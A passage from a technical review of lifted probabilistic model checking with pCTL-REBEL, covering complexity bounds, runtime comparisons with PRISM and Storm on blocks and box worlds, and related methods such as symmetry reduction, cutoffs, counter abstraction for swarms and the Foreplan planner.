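These numbers also limit the length of the algorithm's lists. After the algorithm deletes redundant rules, each description appears at most once in a list, so with five terms and no names, a list has at most 36 rules.

Physical restrictions limit the number of states in the blocks world, since a block can have only one other block directly on top of it. In a network where any computer may have a link to any other, every set of links is possible. Renaming n objects can merge at most n! states into one class. Ten computers have 90 possible directed links and therefore $2^{90}$ states, which leaves at least 3.4 × 10²⁰ classes.

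With only unary relations, which describe one object at a time, the number of classes grows much more slowly. Suppose that each of n machines is either on or off and either intact or broken. There are then four kinds of machine, and a class is determined by how many machines there are of each kind. This gives C(n + 3, 3) classes, a number that grows with the cube of n. For 100 machines, there are 176,851 classes instead of about 10⁶⁰ states.

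### What one round of the algorithm costs

Regression takes fairly little computation if the rules are fixed. For a description with d facts and an outcome with h facts, each fact of the outcome matches one of the d facts or none, so there are at most $(d+1)^h$ cases. A successful move in the blocks world has three facts, so a description with five facts gives at most 216 cases. Most of these cases fail immediately, because a "cl" fact cannot match an "on" fact.

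The number of rules can multiply when the algorithm joins the outcomes of an action. In the worked example, a condition on the way to the goal raised the number of pairs to test from 25 to 225. With a third outcome of 15 partial rules, there would be 3,375 triples to test.

Each pair can also have several most general common specialisations. If the descriptions have u and v variables, the number of ways to identify variables of one with variables of the other is

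$$\sum_{j=0}^{\min(u,v)} \binom{u}{j}\binom{v}{j}\, j!.$$

For {cl(X)} and {on(Y,Z)}, this gives three candidates, of which only the two described earlier are possible. A pair of descriptions with five variables each gives 1,546 candidates, although many are impossible or more specific than others.

Finally, the algorithm has to find redundant rules by testing whether one description subsumes another. According to *Object Identity Reloaded* (2025), a review of logics in which different terms denote different objects, ordinary subsumption is NP-complete, so a proposed match is easy to check, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time in every case.

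The variant in pCTL-REBEL, where different terms must stand for different objects, is also NP-complete. This follows by reduction from the subgraph isomorphism problem, which asks whether a large graph contains a copy of a small one. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (2026) lists this problem among those with machine-checked proofs of NP-completeness. In the reduction, the edges of the small graph become facts with variables, and those of the large graph become facts about named objects. A copy exists exactly when the first description subsumes the second, because different nodes must have different images. *RHOG* (2016), which documents a graph software library, states the same condition for graph matching.

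Even the blocks world contains hard cases. Suppose one description requires several separate stacks of blocks, without saying what is above or below them, and the other lists complete towers. Testing subsumption then means fitting the stacks into the towers without overlap. For example, three stacks of four blocks do not fit into two towers of six, although both have twelve blocks. This is the bin packing problem, which is NP-complete even if each unit of size is represented by a separate block. The test is still manageable for small descriptions, since five variables can match twelve objects in at most 95,040 ways.

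### Three rounds on a small set of rules

A simple example shows how fast the lists can grow. A robot drives through a landscape of junctions, each with a left and a right exit, and chance decides which exit it takes:

- Before: at(X), left(X,Y), right(X,Z).
- With probability 0.5, at(Y) replaces at(X).
- With probability 0.5, at(Z) replaces at(X).

The exits do not change, and roads that have separated never meet again. The goal is to reach a junction with a shelter, described by {at(X), shelter(X)}. As before, the initial list consists of a goal rule and the catch-all.

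In the first round, each outcome gives two partial rules, one that requires a shelter at the junction it leads to and one that leaves this open. Joining the partial rules across the two outcomes gives four rules, with a value of 1 if both exits lead to a shelter, 0.5 if the left one does, 0.5 if the right one does, and 0 with no condition on either. The catch-all replaces the last of these, and the goal rule brings the total to five.

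In every later round, each rule for the left exit joins each rule for the right exit. A list of N rules therefore becomes a list of N² + 1:

| Round | Rules | Junctions in the largest description | Different values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 26 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 677 | 15 | 9 |

Deleting redundant rules does not shorten these lists, because a more general description always has a lower value. The fourth round gives 458,330 rules and the fifth more than 210 billion, and the growth is doubly exponential in the horizon. For a single map with 1,000 junctions, a ground checker has to update only 1,000 values per round. The lifted list covers every map, which is far more than someone with only one map needs.

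Nesting makes this worse if the inner formula returns several descriptions as the goal of the outer one. With four goal descriptions instead of one, and no redundant combinations, the list starts with 5 rules and grows to 29, then 845, then 714,029. A larger inner result therefore lengthens the list in every later round, whereas a ground checker would only have to mark more states as goals.

Most of this growth doesn't occur in the blocks world because a failed move leaves everything unchanged, which makes many combinations redundant. For indefinite horizons, Yang and colleagues report that runtime grows exponentially with the horizon, though still much more slowly than in the junction example.

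Yang and colleagues suggest storing the rules more compactly in first-order decision diagrams. Such a diagram is a graph whose inner nodes test facts and whose leaves hold values. Its value in a state is the largest value that any choice of objects for its variables can reach. Descriptions can share tests in a diagram instead of repeating them in separate rules.

Hescott and Khardon (2014), in *The Complexity of Reasoning with FODD and GFODD*, analysed these diagrams and a more general kind that can also take minimums. For diagrams with only maximums, finding the value in a state is NP-complete. Deciding whether two diagrams always give the same value is $\Pi_2^p$-complete. This class contains questions of the form "for every x, is there a y such that ...?", and researchers believe it is harder than NP. Planners need such equivalence tests to remove redundant parts of a diagram.

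Existing planners often test a simplification only on a sample of states. Hescott and Khardon show that this lowers the worst-case complexity but may give wrong results outside the sample. A slightly worse policy may be acceptable in planning, but in verification an incorrect simplification could lead the checker to certify a property that does not hold. The checker would therefore need the full test or a separate proof of each simplification.

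### When counting over many objects is easy

Researchers in lifted probabilistic inference have studied much more precisely when a computation remains polynomial in the number of objects. Their central problem is weighted first-order model counting, which means adding up the weights of all the worlds with n objects in which a given logical sentence is true. A world's weight is the product of the weights of its facts, and all facts of the same relation have the same weight. If every weight is 1, the sum is the number of these worlds.

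Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting*, discuss the sentence

$$\exists x\, \exists y\, (R(x) \wedge S(x,y) \wedge T(y)),$$

which says that some object with property R has the relation S to some object with property T. To count the worlds where this is false, suppose that k objects have property R and m have property T. None of the km pairs between them may then be in S, while the other n² − km pairs are free. The number of worlds in which the sentence is true is therefore

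$$2^{2n+n^2} - \sum_{k=0}^{n}\sum_{m=0}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\binom{n}{m}\, 2^{n^2-km}.$$

For two objects, this gives 95 of 256 worlds. For ten objects, a sum of 121 terms replaces a search through $2^{120}$ worlds.

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that a similar method works for every sentence with at most two variables. Once the number of objects of each kind is known, the pairs can be treated independently. With three variables, facts about different pairs can depend on each other, as in the rule that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Beame and colleagues constructed a three-variable sentence for which counting is #P₁-complete. #P₁ is the class of counting problems whose only input is a number n, and researchers do not expect its hardest problems to have polynomial-time algorithms.

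The boundary depends on more than the number of variables. Kuusisto and Lutz (2018), in *Weighted model counting beyond two-variable logic*, extended the polynomial result to sentences that also make one relation a function. *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic* (2026) lists further extensions, including quantifiers such as "exactly one". *Weighted First Order Model Counting for Two-variable Logic with Axioms* (2025) adds that counting can remain polynomial if one relation must be acyclic. These constraints are enough to describe block towers, since at most one block sits directly on another, no block sits on two others, and no chain of blocks returns to its start. But counting can become #P₁-hard if two relations must be acyclic, or if two must be linear orders.

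Polynomial time can still be slow, and Tóth and Kuželka (2024) note in *Complexity of Weighted First-Order Model Counting in the Two-Variable Fragment* that the degree of the polynomial is high for most applications. The degree depends on the number of cells, which are the kinds of objects that the sentence can distinguish. With earlier methods, the number of cells grew exponentially with the numbers in quantifiers such as "exactly five". Tóth and Kuželka reduced this to quadratic growth. *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026) reports experiments in which an unoptimised lifted algorithm was sometimes slower than an ordinary counter on small domains.

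Some of this theory applies to MDPs. If the policy and the number of steps are fixed, the probability of reaching a goal is a weighted sum over possible histories. A logical sentence can describe these histories by using a separate copy of each relation for every time step. If the sentence needs only two variables and the starting conditions treat all objects alike, computing the sum takes time polynomial in the number of objects.

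A checker, however, must find the maximum over policies, which is not a weighted count. It must also handle particular starting states, and listing which block is on which breaks the symmetry. Beame and colleagues note that the symmetric methods still work if the known facts have bounded Boolean rank, which roughly means that a few yes-or-no labels per object can reproduce them. With an unlimited horizon, there is no fixed number of time steps to copy. The two-variable boundary does not carry over to model checking, because the tape machine's rules have at most two variables and checking them is EXP-complete.

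### Which families can be checked cheaply

In the following cases, theory allows checking in polynomial time as objects are added, or rules it out:

| Family | Growth with the number of objects |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules, fixed formula with step limits | Polynomial |
| Unlimited horizon, unary relations, fixed number of named objects | Polynomial |
| Unlimited horizon, a few moving objects on a growing map | Polynomial |
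| Unlimited horizon, towers of unnamed blocks | Number of classes grows faster than any polynomial but slower than exponentially |
| Unlimited horizon, unrestricted binary relations | Exponential in the worst case |

In the first case, the final list is the same for all sufficiently large worlds. Matching a description with u variables to a state with n objects takes at most $n^u$ attempts, so the whole check is polynomial in n. The work of computing the list doesn't grow with n, but it can still be prohibitive, as the junction example shows.

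The third case does not need lifting. With c cities, one truck and one box, the truck can be in any city, and the box can be in any city or on the truck. This gives c(c + 1) states on any road map, or 10,100 for 100 cities. A ground checker that leaves out irrelevant objects can therefore handle irregular roads, which hamper the lifted algorithm.

For towers, even the classes become too many at some point. One hundred unnamed blocks have 190,569,292.

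Binary relations take little computation if one side always refers to one of a few named objects, because "in Paris" then works like a unary property. Suppose 20 identical boxes can be in any of seven cities or on either of two trucks. The trucks have 49 combinations of positions, and the boxes can be spread over the nine places in C(28, 8) = 3,108,105 ways. This gives about 152 million classes instead of 6 × 10²⁰ states. Doubling the number of boxes multiplies the number of classes by about 121 and the number of states by more than 10¹⁹. *Lifted Forward Planning in Relational Factored Markov Decision Processes with Concurrent Actions* (Marwitz, Braun and colleagues, 2025) introduced the planner Foreplan, which also has a polynomial bound for interchangeable objects.

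If the property concerns only box b1, a checker can ignore the other 19 boxes. It then has to consider nine places for b1 and 49 combinations for the trucks, or 441 states, however many boxes there are.

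## Runtime experiments against PRISM and Storm

In theory, adding objects should increase pCTL-REBEL's runtime only slightly as long as the horizon is short and the rules name few objects. Yang and colleagues tested how far this holds in practice by comparing the algorithm with PRISM and Storm. They also reported several tasks on which it does badly.

Yang and colleagues wrote an unoptimised research prototype in Prolog (SWI-Prolog 8.0.2). All experiments ran on a 2.4 GHz Intel i5 processor, with a limit of 1,800 seconds for every tool. The two test domains, blocks world and box world, come from a 2008 competition for planning programs. Yang and colleagues removed the rewards from both domains and simplified blocks world to the relations and single move action of their running example. In box world, loading and unloading a box succeed with probability 0.9, and driving succeeds with probability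 0.8.

PRISM and Storm cannot read the competition files, so Yang and colleagues used two existing programs to convert the files into PRISM's language. For their own prototype, they translated the files into Prolog.

### Runs with infinitely many objects

The prototype completed six checks on worlds with infinitely many objects:

| World | Property | Formula | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, moves never fail | a gets onto b within 10 steps | P≥0.5 [F≤10 on(a,b)] | 11 |
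| Blocks | a gets onto b within 10 steps | P≥0.5 [F≤10 on(a,b)] | 226 |
| Blocks | a gets onto b within 5 steps, and c stays on d until then | P≥0.5 [on(c,d) U≤5 on(a,b)] | 7.1 |
| Blocks | the nested formula, with an outer limit of 3 steps and an inner limit of 1 | P≥0.5 [cl(a) U≤3 (on(a,b) ∧ P≥0.8 [P≥0.9 [X cl(e)] U≤1 on(c,d)])] | 1,554 |
| Box | box b1 eventually gets to Paris | P≥0.5 [F bin(b1,paris)] | 0.7 |
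| Box | b1 gets to Paris within 5 steps, and truck t1 stays there until then | P≥0.5 [tin(t1,paris) U≤5 bin(b1,paris)] | 0.365 |

The first two rows compare runtimes with and without moves that can fail. If moves never fail, each action has only one outcome, so the algorithm has nothing to join and finishes about 20 times faster. It is faster even though its answer covers more states, including those that need ten moves. When moves can fail, only states that need at most nine moves pass.

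For the version without failures, Kersting and colleagues reported a runtime of roughly ten minutes with the original REBEL in 2004. The new prototype takes 11 seconds, but computers have become much faster since then, which may explain most of the speedup.

The nested formula came close to the time limit. It requires five rounds: one for "next", one for the inner "until" and three for the outer "until". The constrained property in the row above also requires five rounds, but the nested formula took 219 times as long. With limits of 4 and 2, as in the earlier worked example, the formula needed more than half an hour, and Yang and colleagues relaxed the time limit to solve it.

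The two box-world properties are much easier. Without a road map, a delivery needs at most four successful actions, and the truck can repeat any that fail, so the maximum probability of eventually delivering the box is 1 whenever a truck is available. If t1 has to stay in Paris, another truck can fetch the box. That truck's chance of completing the four actions within five steps is about 0.83, above the threshold of 0.5.

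### Fifteen blocks against nine

PRISM and Storm need a finite model, so Yang and colleagues compared the tools on blocks worlds of increasing size, adding one block at a time. They used a single property, that block a can be put on block b within ten steps with probability at least 0.5. They tried four of PRISM's engines, which are different ways of storing the model and computing with it, and three of Storm's.

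| Tool | Best engine | Most blocks within 1,800 seconds | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | explicit | 8 | 394,353 |
| Storm | sparse | 9 | 4,596,553 |
| pCTL-REBEL | (has only one) | 15 | 65,573,803,186,921 |

Both winning engines store the states one by one. The others rely at least partly on binary decision diagrams, graphs that store a large logical formula compactly by sharing its repeated parts. These symbolic engines can handle very large models in other domains, but they did worse here. A likely reason is that a decision diagram shares only identical parts. Two arrangements that differ by a swap of two blocks involve different facts, so the diagram has to represent both.

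pCTL-REBEL could handle more than 15 blocks. Its runtime levelled off as blocks were added, because only a limited number of blocks can matter within ten moves, and it checked the same property with infinitely many blocks in 226 seconds. Yang and colleagues used the number of blocks as the tool's state bound, so one run covers every size up to that bound, whereas a run of PRISM or Storm covers a single size.

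Yang and colleagues do not give the version numbers of PRISM and Storm, but their preprint dates from 2021, so the versions are about five years old. Newer software and hardware would probably raise the two lower figures, but not by much. Going from eight blocks to nine multiplies the number of arrangements by 12, and going from nine to ten multiplies it by 13. A tenfold improvement would therefore add less than one block. Fifteen blocks have 14 million times as many arrangements as nine, and storing one eight-byte number for each arrangement would take about 525 terabytes.

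PRISM still faces this obstacle. According to its manual, it must in most cases construct the model and compute its set of states before it can check anything. The current manual lists real-time, partially observable and uncertain models among the supported types, but not relational ones.

The exact limits of eight and nine blocks are less certain. With ten blocks, the move rule allows about 284 million moves across all arrangements, and each move has two outcomes. At 16 bytes per outcome, storing them would take about 9 gigabytes, which many computers can hold. Yang and colleagues do not report how much memory their computer had, or whether the runs failed for lack of time or memory.

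### What a different comparison might show

The ground tools had to handle every arrangement separately. Because most blocks are interchangeable, a user could merge arrangements that differ only in the positions of those blocks before running the checker. For 15 blocks, two of them named, this leaves 19,439 classes, less than half a percent of the states that Storm handled in the experiment. The comparison therefore shows a large advantage over straightforward grounding, but not over every way of using a ground checker. pCTL-REBEL still has the advantage of exploiting the symmetry without this preparation, and without requiring a proof that the merged model is correct.

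Converting the files may also have put the symbolic engines at a disadvantage. The size of a decision diagram depends heavily on how the model encodes its facts and the order in which the diagram tests them. For example, a model of nine blocks can use 72 yes-or-no variables, one for each ordered pair of blocks, or nine variables that each record what one block stands on. Yang and colleagues did not test alternative encodings.

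The experiments also fixed the horizon at ten steps and varied only the number of blocks, which is where lifting helps most. With eight blocks, a ground checker considers about 1.4 million moves per round, and each additional step adds one more round of the same size. The lifted lists, however, can grow with every round. If the experiments had fixed the number of blocks at eight and extended the horizon instead, PRISM and Storm would at some point have matched the lifted checker's runtime.

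The comparison covers only runtimes. Yang and colleagues write that they validated the prototype, but they do not report whether all three tools found the same satisfying states. This would have been easy to test for up to eight blocks, and useful because the published pseudocode has errors, described earlier, in the loop condition and the handling of "at most" bounds.

### Unlimited horizons

Without a step limit, the prototype's runtime in the blocks world grows exponentially with the number of rounds. Yang and colleagues investigated this with the property

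$$P_{\ge 0.5}[F\; on(a,b)],$$

for which they varied the number of blocks. They divided each run into two stages. In the first, each round still finds new states from which the goal is reachable. In the second, no new states turn up and only the probabilities change. The second stage took most of the time, and later rounds were more expensive than earlier ones.

The algorithm does the same work whether a round finds new states or only updates a few numbers. In every round, it regresses every description, joins the outcomes and tests for redundant rules, even when this only reproduces the descriptions it already has.

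Suppose that the hardest states need four successful moves and that the procedure stops when no value changes by more than 0.001. Four rounds are enough to find every state that can reach the goal. The hardest states then have the value 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. The procedure continues for five more rounds, which raise this value to about 0.9999.

None of these five rounds can affect the answer, because every state that can reach the goal has already passed the threshold of 0.5 and the values never fall. With a threshold of 0.9, some of the rounds would matter, but they would only update the values in an existing list. Yang and colleagues suggest optimising the second stage and expect this to help with all properties that have no step limit. The first stage would remain slow, since it has to find a separate description for each relevant pattern of blocks within the state bound.

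### Road maps

The box world took 0.7 seconds when trucks could drive between any two cities. Yang and colleagues then added road maps, which the benchmark generates automatically, and asked whether box b1 can eventually reach city0 with probability at least 0.5. The prototype could handle maps of at most eight cities within half an hour, and its runtime grew exponentially with map size.

A map makes the cities distinguishable and also increases the number of rules. Without a map, a single drive rule with variables covers every journey. The seven-city map in Yang and colleagues' paper has 14 two-way roads. If each direction needs its own rule, there are 28 drive rules, and the algorithm has to regress every description through all of them. The resulting descriptions also name cities, so a more general description rarely makes them redundant.

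Yang and colleagues did not run PRISM or Storm on these maps, but both would probably have done well. A ground checker that leaves out the irrelevant boxes has only 640 states to check with eight cities and two trucks, and Storm handled more than four million in the blocks world. Storm would therefore probably finish almost at once on a map that takes the lifted prototype up to half an hour.

The experiment does not separate the effects of the map and the unlimited horizon. On a road map, a truck may need several drives to reach the box, so the algorithm needs more rounds than in a world where every city is one drive away. A step limit might make larger maps manageable, but Yang and colleagues report no such runs.

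### Conditions, nesting and an unexplained runtime

The choice of operator also affects the runtime. "Next" is the cheapest, since it needs only one round. To compare "eventually" with "until", Yang and colleagues checked two formulas with a limit of seven steps:

| Formula | Seconds |
|---|---|
| P≤0.9 [F≤7 on(a,b)] | 18.494 |
| P≤0.9 [on(c,d) U≤7 on(a,b)] | 0.733 |

They conclude that "until" generally takes less computation because its condition excludes states. This is plausible for longer horizons, where each excluded state saves work in all later rounds. But a condition also splits cases. In the earlier worked example, requiring c to be on d increased the combined rules in a single round from 12 to 35. One pair of measurements cannot show which effect is usually larger.

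For the nested formula in the table of infinite worlds, the runtime grew exponentially with either of the two step limits, but it was more sensitive to the inner one. Raising the inner limit gives the outer formula more goal descriptions, which lengthens its list in every round, while raising the outer limit by one step only adds one round at the end. It therefore helps to keep the inner limit as low as possible when writing such a property.

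Two of the reported runtimes are hard to reconcile. Checking that c stays on d until a is on b takes 7.1 seconds with a limit of five steps in the table of infinite worlds, but 0.733 seconds with a limit of seven in the comparison of operators. The different thresholds don't explain the gap, because the algorithm applies them only after the last round. In the same world, the seven-step check has to perform the same five rounds as the shorter one and then two more, so it cannot be ten times faster.

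The two runs must therefore have differed in some other way, unless one of the numbers is a misprint. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference or state how many blocks the seven-step runs allowed. A small state bound could account for it, because the algorithm would then discard the larger descriptions. Moves that never fail could also account for it, since they made checking the ten-step property 20 times faster. Until this is clear, one can't safely combine the two sets of measurements. For instance, comparing the 18.494 seconds for seven steps with the 226 seconds for ten may not show how much time each further step adds, because the runs may have used different settings.

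Rerunning the formulas would settle the matter. Yang and colleagues promised to publish the experiments once a journal had accepted the article, and the implementation is now available online. No independent replication seems to have appeared, so all the measurements come from the algorithm's designers.

### The theorem and the half-hour limit

None of the six runs on infinite worlds depends on Theorem 1, which replaces a state-bounded infinite model with a finite one. Five have a step limit, and the sixth, in which b1 eventually gets to Paris, needs only a few objects, so the lists stay finite without any state bound.

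The theorem is needed for properties such as "a eventually gets onto b", and the prototype's runtime grows exponentially on these. The experiments are good evidence that pCTL-REBEL can check simple properties with short horizons for any number of blocks, but they do not show that it can make practical use of the theorem's guarantee for unlimited horizons.

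## Other ways to handle many objects

Several other methods avoid listing every arrangement of many objects, and some handle cases that pCTL-REBEL cannot. They differ in what varies across the family of systems, what they return (a probability, a verdict or a policy), and whether one result holds for every system size. A method may have to start again when an object is added, even if it can merge trillions of states into a few million.

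### Counting identical components

Ten identical machines, each either on or off, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint states. If neither the property nor the rules name a particular machine, only the number of running machines matters, and this number has 11 possible values. In general, n components with two states each give n + 1 cases instead of 2ⁿ. With M states each, they give

$$\binom{M+n-1}{n}$$

cases instead of Mⁿ, for example 66 instead of 59,049 for ten components with three states.

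This technique, called symmetry reduction, relies on the same renaming argument as the tower patterns in the blocks world. *Symmetry Reduction for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2006) showed that it also works for Markov chains and MDPs. The merged model satisfies the same pCTL formulas as the full one, provided that swapping two components does not change the basic facts in the formula.

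They illustrate the merging with two processes that both start in state 0. One of them moves to state 1 or state 2, each with probability 0.5, and then the other does the same. If the second process picks state 2 while the first is there, the first moves to state 1. The full model has eight states. The merged model records which states are occupied but not by which process, so it has five: {0,0}, {0,1}, {0,2}, {1,1} and {1,2}. From {0,2}, the full model has two outcomes with probability 0.5 each, which differ only in which process ends up in state 2. The merged model adds their probabilities, so {0,2} leads to {1,2} with probability 1. From {0,1}, the processes reach {1,2} with probability 0.5. The probability of ending in {1,2} is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 in both models.

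Kwiatkowska and her co-authors built a prototype into PRISM and tested it on four network protocols, using a Pentium 4 with one gigabyte of memory. The absolute times are now of historical interest only, but the ratios still show what merging achieves:

| Protocol | Components | States | After merging | Seconds, full model | Seconds, merged model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a network cable (CSMA/CD) | 6 | 3.2 × 10⁸ | 813,520 | 21,511 | 491 |
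| Randomised consensus | 10 | 2.8 × 10⁹ | 136,708 | 27,668 | 412 |
| Randomised consensus | 16 | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.5 million | over 24 hours | 19,168 |
| Agreement despite faulty members | 12 | 3.6 × 10¹² | 3.3 million | 1,430 | 57 |
| Agreement despite faulty members | 20 | 9.5 × 10¹⁹ | 91 million | out of memory | 740 |
| Peer-to-peer file sharing | 7 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 13 million | out of memory | 3,556 |

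The times cover only the checking. The prototype first builds the full model as a decision diagram and then merges states by sorting the components. For the agreement protocol with 20 members, building took 1,503 seconds and merging took 237, together more than twice as long as the check. Merging can also make a diagram larger, because it destroys regular patterns. With four peers, it reduced the file-sharing model to a twentieth of its states, but the diagram grew from 2,735 nodes to 28,684. The user had to identify the symmetry by hand, and each row of the table is a separate run for one number of components.

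Another method, counter abstraction, rewrites the model description so that its variables are counts, which avoids building the full model. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that it works well when there are many processes with few local states each. However, it needs one counter per local state, and a process with ten yes-or-no variables can have 1,024 local states.

Counting also requires components with states of their own, such as "on" or "waiting". A block's position refers to another block, so counts lose information. For example, four blocks can form two towers of two, or a tower of three and a single block. Both arrangements have two clear blocks, but uncovering the bottom block takes one move in a tower of two and two moves in a tower of three. pCTL-REBEL keeps these relations between blocks in its descriptions.

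### Sizes beyond which nothing new can happen

A finite check can cover systems of every size if they have a cutoff, a number of components such that any property that holds for all systems up to that size also holds for all larger ones.

Suppose a fleet of robots shares a corridor that only one may occupy at a time. A robot that finds the corridor empty gets ready and enters in a later step. A single robot has nothing to collide with, but two robots can both get ready while the corridor is empty and then both enter. The same collision can happen in any larger fleet while the other robots wait.

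If a robot instead looks and enters in one step, checking all the states with two robots finds no collision. The same holds for larger fleets. If two robots in a larger fleet ended up in the corridor together, we could delete all the other robots from that sequence of events. Every remaining step would still be possible, since a robot needs only an empty corridor to enter, and removing robots cannot fill it. The two robots would then collide on their own, which the check has ruled out. The cutoff for this rule and this property is therefore two.

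A different rule can have a different cutoff. Suppose the corridor has a heavy door, and a robot can enter only while another robot holds it open from outside. Two robots can never be inside together, because the one holding the door is still outside. With three, one can hold the door while the other two go in, so someone who tested only two robots would wrongly conclude that the rule is safe. The argument for a cutoff of two fails here because deleting the robot at the door would make both entries impossible.

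A proof that a number is a cutoff usually shows that smaller and larger systems can imitate each other. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013), a larger system imitates a smaller one by having each extra agent copy agent 1. This approach restricts the result to a narrower class of systems. *Regular Model Checking Approach to Knowledge Reasoning over Parameterized Systems* (2021) notes that most cutoff methods must be tuned for each class.

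Cutoffs can also be too large to use. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) gives an example in which each process has two cycles of states, with lengths p₁ and p₂ that have no common factor. Some process can reach a particular state only when there are at least p₁p₂ + 1 processes. With cycles of 7 and 11 states, the minimum is 78, so a check of 77 processes would wrongly find the state unreachable. For protocols in which one process can broadcast to all others, cutoffs can grow faster than any fixed tower of exponentials in the size of a single process.

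Probabilities create a further difficulty. If each of n robots breaks down in the next step with probability 0.01, independently of the others, the probability that at least one breaks down is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 0.01 for one robot, 0.049 for five, 0.059 for six and 0.63 for a hundred, and it rises with every added robot. Whether it is at most 0.05 does stop changing, since the answer is yes for up to five robots and no for six or more. But this follows from the formula, and checking a few sizes would not have proved it.

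Even with random outcomes, the blocks world has something like a cutoff. In the earlier ten-step example, the list of descriptions stops growing at 12 blocks. The robots differ because all n can break down in a single step, whereas a move involves at most three blocks. A step limit therefore makes the number of objects irrelevant only if each step also involves a limited number of them.

### Probabilistic swarms of unknown size

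In *A Counter Abstraction Technique for Verifying Properties of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (2022), Lomuscio and Pirovano wrote that they knew of no cutoff results for stochastic systems. The nearest work they cite concerns a special class of network protocols in which larger networks eventually behave like smaller ones. Their method does not use cutoffs. It takes as input a model of the environment and a set of agent templates, each a small MDP for one kind of robot. Any number of robots may follow each template, and robots can act alone, together with the environment or all at once.

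Exact counts would again give infinitely many states, because there is no limit on the number of robots. An abstraction that covers all swarm sizes must therefore drop part of the count. Commonly, it records only whether a local state holds no robots, one robot or many. Suppose that many robots are working, none is broken, and then one breaks down. The number still working is one if the swarm has two robots, but "many" if it has three. The abstract model doesn't record the swarm's size, so it must allow both outcomes. As a result, it also allows sequences of events that no real swarm can follow, such as one in which robots break down forever and many are still working.

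Lomuscio and Pirovano's method likewise produces an over-approximation, a model that contains every real course of events and possibly some impossible ones. If a bad event has a probability of at most 0.01 in this model, the bound holds for every swarm. If the probability in the model is higher, an impossible course of events may be the cause, so the method gives no verdict. No method can always give a verdict, because the general problem is undecidable. The properties are written in PLTL, a logic that bounds the probability of statements about whole courses of events.

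They implemented the procedure on top of PRISM and applied it to robots moving along a track, robots foraging for food and a jammed communication channel. An earlier version, presented in Lomuscio and Pirovano's *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems*, required all robots to be of the same kind and covered only one form of property. *Parameterised Verification of Strategic Properties in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, also by Lomuscio and Pirovano, gives a procedure for checking what some agents can achieve whatever the others do. This procedure is complete for one logic and partial for another.

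These results can hold for every size without a step limit, a case that Theorem 1 leaves out. However, the agents have a fixed, finite set of local states and cannot form structures such as towers.

### Acting on many objects at once

A rule such as move(A,B,C) changes the facts about a fixed number of objects, but some decisions concern any number of objects at once. In the running example of Marwitz and colleagues, a mayor fights an epidemic with travel bans and can ban any subset of the citizens from travelling in one step. With eight citizens, there are 2⁸ = 256 possible decisions. Each citizen is either sick or healthy and either travelling or at home, and the town may or may not have an epidemic, which gives 2¹⁷ = 131,072 states.

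Foreplan, their planning algorithm, replaces these states with histograms, which record how many objects are in each condition. If the citizens are indistinguishable, the state consists of the number of sick citizens, the number of travelling citizens and whether there is an epidemic. With eight citizens, this leaves 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 states. Since it makes no difference which individuals the mayor picks, a decision specifies only how many travellers and how many non-travellers to ban. With five travellers and three others, there are 6 × 4 = 24 decisions, such as banning three of the travellers and two of the others.

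Foreplan must also compute the probabilities between histograms. Suppose that, during an epidemic, each of the eight citizens will be sick in the next step with probability 0.7. The probability of exactly five sick citizens is then

$$\binom{8}{5} \times 0.7^5 \times 0.3^3 \approx 0.25,$$

where the first factor counts the 56 ways to choose who is sick. If the citizens start in different conditions, the algorithm applies such a formula to each group and adds up the combinations that give the same total.

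Foreplan can count the sick and the travelling separately because nothing in this model depends on whether the same person is both. If a citizen's risk depended on both current health and remote work, Foreplan would have to count all four combinations of the two. To find out which conditions it must count together, Foreplan draws a cost graph with one node per condition and connects two nodes if they concern the same objects and jointly affect an outcome or a reward. It then keeps one histogram for each maximal clique, which is a set of nodes that are all connected to each other and that no other node could join.

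Marwitz and colleagues prove that the runtime is polynomial in the number of objects and exponential in both the number of cliques and the size of the largest one. Clique size has a strong effect. With 20 objects, a histogram has 21 possible values for one yes-or-no condition, 1,771 for two joint conditions, and 888,030 for three.

The definition also allows histograms over pairs, for relations such as friendship, but totals over pairs do not always determine what happens next. Suppose each sick friend infects a healthy person with probability 0.5. If two healthy people have one sick friend each, the expected number of new infections is 1. If one of them has two sick friends and the other has none, it is 0.75, even though both situations have two pairs of a healthy person with a sick friend. Counting is therefore safest for facts about single objects, such as being sick or travelling.

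In the experiments, Marwitz and colleagues compared Foreplan with symbolic value iteration, which uses decision diagrams, and with approximate linear programming (ALP), which estimates values as a weighted sum of simple functions. A faster, approximate version of Foreplan uses the same idea as ALP on histograms. The table shows the largest problems that each method solved:

| Test problem | Time limit | Symbolic value iteration | ALP | Foreplan | Approximate Foreplan |
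|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic (citizens) | 2 hours | 10 | 15 | 20 | 191 |
| Computer network (computers) | 2 hours | 11 | 12 | 64 | 94 |
| Box world with three cities (boxes and trains) | 15 hours | 2 | 9 | 9 | 30 |

Foreplan's reported speedup is at least four orders of magnitude. The exact version is that much faster than symbolic value iteration in the computer network (44,413 times with 11 computers) and the box world (83,227 times with two boxes and trains). In the epidemic with ten citizens, the exact version is only 91 times faster, while the approximate version is 14,000 times faster. The approximate version picked a wrong action in at most 2.98% of cases in the epidemic tests with two to ten citizens. With nine boxes and trains, Foreplan is only about three times as fast as ALP.

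Foreplan is a planner and does not check pCTL formulas. Like REBEL, it looks for the policy with the highest expected reward, so its values are not probabilities of reaching a goal. Each run also covers only one fixed number of citizens.

### Families that differ in their probabilities

Members of a family can have the same objects and still behave differently. *Policies Grow on Trees* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that has to carry coffee to a desk across a slippery floor. A chair may stand in any of several places, and each place gives a separate MDP. For each position, the task is to find a policy that reaches the desk with probability at least 0.99, or to show that none exists.

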